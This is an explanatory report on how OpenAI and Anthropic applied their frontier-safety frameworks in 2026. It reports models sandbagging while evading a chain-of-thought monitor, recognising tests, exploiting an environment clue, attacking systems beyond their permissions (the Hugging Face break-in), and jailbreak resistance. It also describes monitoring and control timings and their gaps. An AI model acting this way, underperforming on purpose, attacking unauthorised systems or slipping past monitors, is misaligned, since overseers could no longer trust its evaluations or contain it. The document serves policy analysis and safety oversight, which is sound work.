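Some of that success may have come from memory. In one task, Astra received a description of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different known flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. OpenAI concluded that old flaws in the training data might have inflated the scores, so it built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

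Saturation is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide danger at the level a test was designed for, because the model has already passed and the test may have been too easy to show that it could give real help. Saturation also makes it hard to tell how far beyond the threshold a model has gone. Each replacement test needs a new indicative threshold, which outsiders can't compare with the old one, so a company could abuse the process by changing tests whenever a result was inconvenient. OpenAI reduced suspicion of this by starting to replace its Critical biology tests before it tested Astra, and by reporting results from the retired tests one last time.

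### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might behave differently from how it would in real use. Apollo Research looked for signs of such recognition in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. References to being tested appeared in 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the figure for Astra was 51%. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

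GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests. Apollo was testing it for deception and sabotage, not for dangerous skills. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, partly because of these signs and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

A capability rating could be too low if the model sandbags, meaning it does badly on purpose. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this without getting caught. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors on a set of programming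 tasks.

A fall of 16 percentage points would be enough to affect a rating, since it would have taken Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench from 48% to about 32%, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when OpenAI tells it to. OpenAI has not shown that Astra ever sandbagged on its own initiative. That matters because the framework's Research Category for sandbagging covers models with both the ability and the propensity to do it. But if a company cannot catch covert sandbagging, it will also struggle to show that the propensity is absent. Testing a version that doesn't refuse solves only part of the problem, since a model can answer every question and still get some wrong on purpose.

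GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the biology tests for High, although a stronger model would be expected to score better. Mowshowitz mentioned sandbagging as a concern, though he said this was more because he worried about sandbagging in general than because he cared about those scores. The drop could also have an innocent cause, such as more refusals or ordinary variation between runs.

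Models can also exploit clues that testers leave by accident. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct, but the testers did not tell the model this. Some unfinished versions of the model worked it out because the name of a setting in the test environment contained the words "single_true". With that knowledge, a model could expect to score about 20% by guessing, and the indicative threshold was only 30%. The clue could have led OpenAI to overestimate the model, and OpenAI found the problem only by reading the transcripts.

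### Tests that differ from the real threat

OpenAI has to use proxies, which are harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones, and some of them are very different from the real threat. In one test for the Critical rating, models predict how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI used results from an experiment with harmless stand-in viruses that could not reproduce and had no new mutations. An attacker designing a pathogen would have to invent mutations, and would care about much more than cell entry. Another test uses viruses that infect only bacteria.

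A proxy can also fail to measure the harmless skill it is meant to test. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, but it scored the designs using another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. It dropped the test partly because it expected it would get harder to tell whether a model understood biology better or had just learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes.

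Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on its test of evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer and had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and it remained uncertain whether the plan would work in practice.

OpenAI has been adding more realistic tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked by itself in a simulated laboratory. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. This is closer to the threat of a model that runs the whole process without a person, but the model faced contaminated samples or faulty equipment only if someone had programmed them into the simulation.

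The best available evidence for a High rating would come from uplift studies in which beginners do real, harmless laboratory work. These studies test the person and the model together, including when beginners handle equipment clumsily or describe problems badly, which question sets leave out. They are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a careful trial of one model could easily finish after the next had replaced it.

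## What happened when a model reached the highest level?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had put a model at the top level of its Preparedness Framework. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. In the weeks before, OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest and promised to rewrite the framework.

### What the framework required

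Under the 2025 text, a Critical rating in any Tracked Category requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI planned to define that standard in a later update, which it expected to publish before any model reached the level.

The halt rule was for a model that reached Critical before OpenAI had written the standard in its planned update. If OpenAI had written the standard in time, it would have had to apply that standard to a model rated Critical, but not necessarily to halt.

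OpenAI did not define "further development", which could mean only training the model, or also testing it and using it inside the company. OpenAI had to specify the safeguards, which is easier than building them, and did not have to publish them. However, a separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

The 2023 version exempted work that made a Critical model safer. The 2025 halt rule has no such exemption, so taken literally, it would require OpenAI to stop even the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

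OpenAI could act without being certain. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

### The Hugging Face incident came first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on an unreleased model other than Astra. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards as part of its testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It was not monitoring the model either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

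OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

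The pause is weak evidence that the halt rule works, because a company whose model has just attacked another business might well stop training for two weeks without any framework. In its September account, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The pause could also be read as a response to the Critical threshold, since Fortune described it alongside the framework's commitment to stop at Critical, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

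The incident, the most serious known failure during development, also revealed a weakness in the levels, because the strictest rules did not apply to the model involved. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model that attacked Hugging Face did not have that rating. Below Critical, OpenAI requires much less protection during development. At High, its rule on internal misalignment safeguards covers only large-scale deployment within the company, and a test run does not clearly count as that.

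### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's evaluations of Astra in early August showed large advances in hacking and in programming without human help. On the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced stricter isolation, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stronger requirements.

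OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would still release Astra eventually.

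On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. It also said that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it told reporters it was rewriting.

Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it announced that further tests had confirmed the Critical rating and that it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

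### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer internal version, which contained 20 serious flaws, while using far less text. Astra found two unreported flaws during that test, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and turned them into working attacks. These results are closer to the framework's definition than a benchmark score is, because the threshold concerns new flaws in real, well-protected systems.

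The results still do not match the definition exactly, because it requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes results for only a few pieces of software. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and did not say whether Astra had met this part of the definition or the part about new attack strategies. If OpenAI erred, it probably erred on the side of caution, since it could have used the word "many" to argue for a High rating and avoid the halt rule.

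### Safeguards and their cost

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could lead to severe harm. A malicious user might use it for an attack, or Astra might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second risk existed inside the company before any customer had access.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this gap may reflect the choice of prompts. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the prompts in a similar set of tests were designed to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models were expected. Half of those prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

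Refusals were only one layer. Other systems looked for misuse, and Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk.

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to assess the danger from the model itself. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and recorded whether they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

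These are large improvements, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Apollo Research had found that Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, adding that the lack of observed failures did not show that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

OpenAI also relied heavily on monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first detection. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for a model that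 can hack quickly.

OpenAI said this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model for the monitored work. If Astra runs on 100 chips, monitoring it takes the equivalent of roughly 20 more. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it if "the machine" means all of OpenAI's computers, since unmonitored work requires no extra chips, but the amount is still substantial. OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools in all models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. It then extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

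In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

### A restricted release

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but withheld its most advanced cybersecurity functions. It first gave those to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The hacking results OpenAI had published on 1 September came from a version with this fuller access, so ordinary users could not expect the same help.

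The restrictions hindered defenders, because a business looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same abilities as an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that it would block some legitimate work and warned that the monitors might also interrupt harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the company's programming interface would stop.

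This approach fits the framework quite well. OpenAI had listed restricting access to trustworthy users as one way to show that a deployment is safe, and the company could partly separate Astra's most dangerous known ability from the rest of the product.

### Which work stopped?

OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. Its posts describe several overlapping pauses.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | What happened next |
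|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra activities below the new security requirements | 7 August | A significant number were still paused on 18 August |
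| The large frontier reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated | OpenAI was still holding them back on 1 September |
| Astra training and evaluations that met the new requirements | Not stopped under the 7 August rule | They continued |

The last row shows where OpenAI's conduct differed most clearly from the framework, which requires it to halt development until a standard exists. OpenAI instead set new requirements and halted only the work that didn't meet them.

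OpenAI could reply that these requirements were the standard, so the halt no longer applied to work that met them. The timing makes this hard to judge. OpenAI published its first list of controls within a day of deciding it could not rule out Critical. On 18 August, it said it had spent the weeks since the incident defining stronger requirements and had "started implementing" them. Some version of a standard presumably existed on 7 August, but outsiders cannot tell how complete it was.

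OpenAI also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the rest, which was sensible because more training could produce an even more capable model. But it restarted the large run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. By the time of the announcement, the company was still finishing and protecting a dangerous model, but had also resumed work on a potentially more dangerous successor.

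### Was there a published Critical standard?

OpenAI published many of its safeguards before the release, but no Critical standard that a safeguard could pass or fail. The closest thing was a section of the 1 September announcement on safeguards for critical capabilities, where OpenAI wrote that its protections must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the definition, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model.

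These are goals, and OpenAI did not say what rate of successful misuse would be too high, how fast "rapidly" was, or how much evidence of alignment it needed. It gave figures for some safeguards, such as the refusal rate, but no minimum to compare them with. Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* about the High standard also applies here. For Critical, the company had to set a stricter standard under time pressure, with a product nearly finished.

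OpenAI may have used more precise limits internally. That would satisfy the halt rule, which requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but does not mention publishing them. However, readers couldn't use unpublished limits to check whether OpenAI kept its word.

OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and it did not. This was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had not promised the update. But it had some warning, because it had been treating new models as High for cybersecurity since February 2026, six months before it said it could not rule out Critical. The May Frontier Governance Framework did not replace the missing update, since OpenAI wrote in it that it would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

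### The promised rewrite and the November account

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a revised Preparedness Framework, more than three months after promising one. Its *Safety* page lists no new framework between early October and 9 November, though it does list an updated Model Spec in October and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, in November. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which it built for security work.

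On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The company had concluded from the July incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

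OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The automatic stop improves on the August procedure, in which staff might take half an hour to assess an alert. But the 35 seconds are counted from the instruction, so stopping quickly makes little difference if the monitors miss the problem or staff take a long time to decide.

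OpenAI organised this account by the stages of a model's life cycle, while the Preparedness Framework sorts safeguards by capability level. Organising by stage suits the Hugging Face problem, where the danger arose in testing and the model's capability level was a poor guide to it. But describing current practice does not replace a rule about what must happen at Critical, because a company can change its practice without having to explain which commitment it has changed.

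Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a pilot in which outside organisations would work within the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They could in principle check the kinds of judgements that outsiders had to take on trust in the Astra case. Sam Altman had said outside researchers would have "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

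By December OpenAI was also arguing for thresholds that several companies would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed limit on capability. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The plan does not settle where the limits would be or how a company would pass the checks.

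### Did the framework work?

The case for the framework is that it made OpenAI act on a danger before Astra hurt anyone. The company had described the threshold 16 months in advance. When tests suggested that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI said so publicly within a day, although nobody outside the company could have known. It then delayed an important product, accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and withheld some of the model's most valuable functions from most customers. It did this even though Anthropic had, six months earlier, dropped its own commitment to pause.

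OpenAI's 7 August statement supports this reading. The company described the framework as a guide for identifying progress and planning its response. It compared the case with biology in 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached High. If the framework is a guide, OpenAI used it more or less as intended.

A literal halt might also have been worse. If it had barred OpenAI from running Astra, the company would have been left with a dangerous model that it could not study or improve. The extra training made Astra refuse more requests and, in tests, stop attacking systems it had no permission to access, but OpenAI needed to keep running the model to learn whether those changes worked.

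The case against OpenAI's response is that it replaced a rule with its own judgement when the rule mattered. OpenAI decided which work was safe enough to continue, how strict the new requirements were, when the evidence justified a Critical rating and whether the safeguards were sufficient. The CEO had the final say. Readers of the 2025 text would have expected OpenAI to halt work and set a new standard, but it paused only some of the work and published a series of blog posts.

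The timing of the formal rating made the halt rule especially easy to satisfy. In biology, OpenAI had treated models as High as soon as it could not rule that level out. Had it done the same with Astra, it would have treated the model as Critical from 7 August, and the halt rule would have applied. Instead, it confirmed the rating 25 days later and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly had a Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate.

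The first reading is right about the threshold, but the second is closer to what happened with the halt rule. The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to look for a specific danger and made it awkward to stay silent after finding one. It probably also led to the extra restrictions on Astra after 7 August, which went beyond the response to Hugging Face. But the threshold did not determine how much work would stop or what would allow it to resume. An exemption for safety work would have been enough to avoid the perverse result of a literal halt, but it would not have covered a large training run for Astra's successors.

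With Astra, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous function from the public and sell the rest. That approach may be much harder to apply to a model rated Critical for AI self-improvement. A model that fully automates AI research would be most dangerous, and most valuable, inside OpenAI itself, where restricting customers' access would not reduce the risk.

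## How does Anthropic's policy work, and what did its 2026 rewrite change?

OpenAI first faced its halt rule in August 2026 and stopped only some of the work. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now mainly commits the company to publishing its safety goals and its own risk assessments, and its leaders decide whether to go ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

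### The 2023 design

Anthropic originally paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The levels mattered because Anthropic would have to wait if a model was about to reach a threshold and the matching safeguards were not ready.

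Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped making safeguards a condition of launch would give every team in the company a reason to help build them. It had also hoped that other companies might copy the policy, and that a model publicly crossing a threshold could persuade governments to act. Anthropic expected to need that help because it doubted that one company could provide the strictest safeguards alone.

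The first version had quite rigid rules for testing. For example, Anthropic had to run its evaluations every three months and leave a sixfold scaling buffer between the model it tested and the threshold. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not always followed these rules exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and designed the tests in one area without the buffer in mind. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

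Version 2.0, from October 2024, therefore extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It also required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than rely on tests named in advance.

The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

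### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its main concern was that a model might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic did not know whether its models could do this. The models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Under version 2.0, being unable to make a convincing case that the risk was low was reason enough to act. OpenAI reached much the same position two months later with ChatGPT agent.

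The safeguards against misuse followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024. It had four layers:

- **Access controls** match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted biology laboratory can get exemptions that the public cannot.
- **Real-time classifiers**, separate models that check requests and answers as they pass, block dangerous content before the user sees it.
- **Slower monitoring** uses a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious.
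- **Rapid response** finds new jailbreaks, including through payments to outsiders who report them, and retrains the classifiers to stop them.

ASL-3 also required better protection of the model weights. In the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a jailbreak that works on everything would arm far more people than a stolen model would, and that only a few employees could steal one. The argument is fair for biological weapons, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic narrowed the standard just when it had to meet it.

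Anthropic still counts ASL-3 as the policy's main success. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers, which it managed to run at a reasonable cost. It had less success persuading governments. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to settle how much its models helped, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic could therefore say only that it couldn't rule out the risk, which is a weak case for asking everyone else to slow down.

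### Version 3.0: separating plans from recommendations

By early 2026 Anthropic thought the higher levels would be much harder to meet. It cited a report defining security levels for model weights by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND judged the top level, SL5, "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

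The main change was to split the old safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The table summarises both lists as of version 3.4.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical and biological weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
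| **New chemical and biological weapons:** replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make a similar argument that holds for well-funded attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
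| **Automated research and development:** does the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speeds it up | Research ambitious security methods, log and analyse all critical AI development, and improve alignment and jailbreak testing | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic thinks that to meet the last recommendation, a company with such a model would need controls that even its own chief executive could not bypass.

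In the right-hand column, Anthropic now asks for arguments instead of listing required controls, as it once did. It explains that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments, ideally under national regulation. Each developer judges its own arguments until that happens.

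Anthropic also changed the list of risks. Williams and Freund note that it removed nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a reference to cyber operations, without giving a reason, and suggest that it may no longer expect these to cause catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz found it odd to leave out cyber risks, even if hacking alone is rarely catastrophic. Cybersecurity was the first area in which a model reached the highest level under OpenAI's framework.

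### The Roadmap

The second part of version 3.0 is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says it will openly grade its progress, but they are not hard commitments. The company can change them, although it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it fell short.

One completed goal shows how the grading works. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find. The system would target the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6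 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September.

This is a better goal than "improve our safeguards", because it has a deadline and something to compare the result with. But Anthropic itself wrote the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Some goals are also much easier to meet. One required Anthropic only to launch ambitious security research projects, which it did within about six weeks. It then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for each project.

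### Risk Reports and who approves them

The third part of version 3.0 is the recurring Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that add significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

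The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide how to act on it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a separate body that can appoint directors to Anthropic's board.

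Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covered a model that had crossed the threshold for automated AI research and had so much removed from its public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic would "work toward" outside review.

### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic kept a few conditional promises to delay its work, all of which depend on its competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

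- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay its own work until it does.

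A third promise covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are similarly advanced and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that everyone else was safe. OpenAI's clause on rivals also lets a careless competitor affect the rules, but OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may lower them, whereas Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and may raise them.

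### Which promises changed

The rewrite changes what Anthropic will do when its models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund, who compared the old and new texts, stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

| Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No general promise; delays only in the two competitor scenarios |
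| Protection of model weights against state-backed theft at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry, with related research as a Roadmap goal |
| A case showing that misalignment risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation for the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Safeguards specified two levels ahead | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
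| ASL-3 protections | Still a firm commitment |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out that ability was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold for that ability, shown in the third row. Although Anthropic had voluntarily written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it no longer had to produce the full case once a model crossed the threshold.

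### From version 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months. The most important change came in April, when version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly makes up for version 3.0's narrow conditions for outside review, since a body other than management can now insist on one. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

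The threshold for automated AI research proved hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity, because doubling their output does not necessarily double the pace of progress. The policy now gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. A year of doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), the same as two normal years.

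Under version 3.4, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

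If a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from nine times to four, and automated researchers brought it back up to nine, AI would be contributing enormously, but the pace of progress would not have doubled. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably continue, and that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The risk is that progress could speed up suddenly if the shortage ends, with the automated researchers already in place.

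Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who see complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. But employees who see the complete reports are also a check on the company's redactions, because they can object if the public version is misleading.

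In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish account of a Financial Times report.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The 186-page report concluded that none of the risks it examined was higher than "low", but it was less reassuring than Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. It also revealed Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

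Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August argues this part of the case as a chain of numbered claims. It first divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow ones. The risk from each kind is the product of three quantities:

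risk = probability that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is the most important. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at hiding what they were doing. Anthropic then argues that the known misalignment does little harm and that widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the latter with its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Finally, it argues that its monitoring would probably catch a model that tried something catastrophic, since the model would have to plan at length and would give itself away at least once.

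In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted that current models probably lack strong covert abilities, but he disputed the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread unknown misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests and monitoring have already missed it, so there is little reason to expect them to stop the harm.

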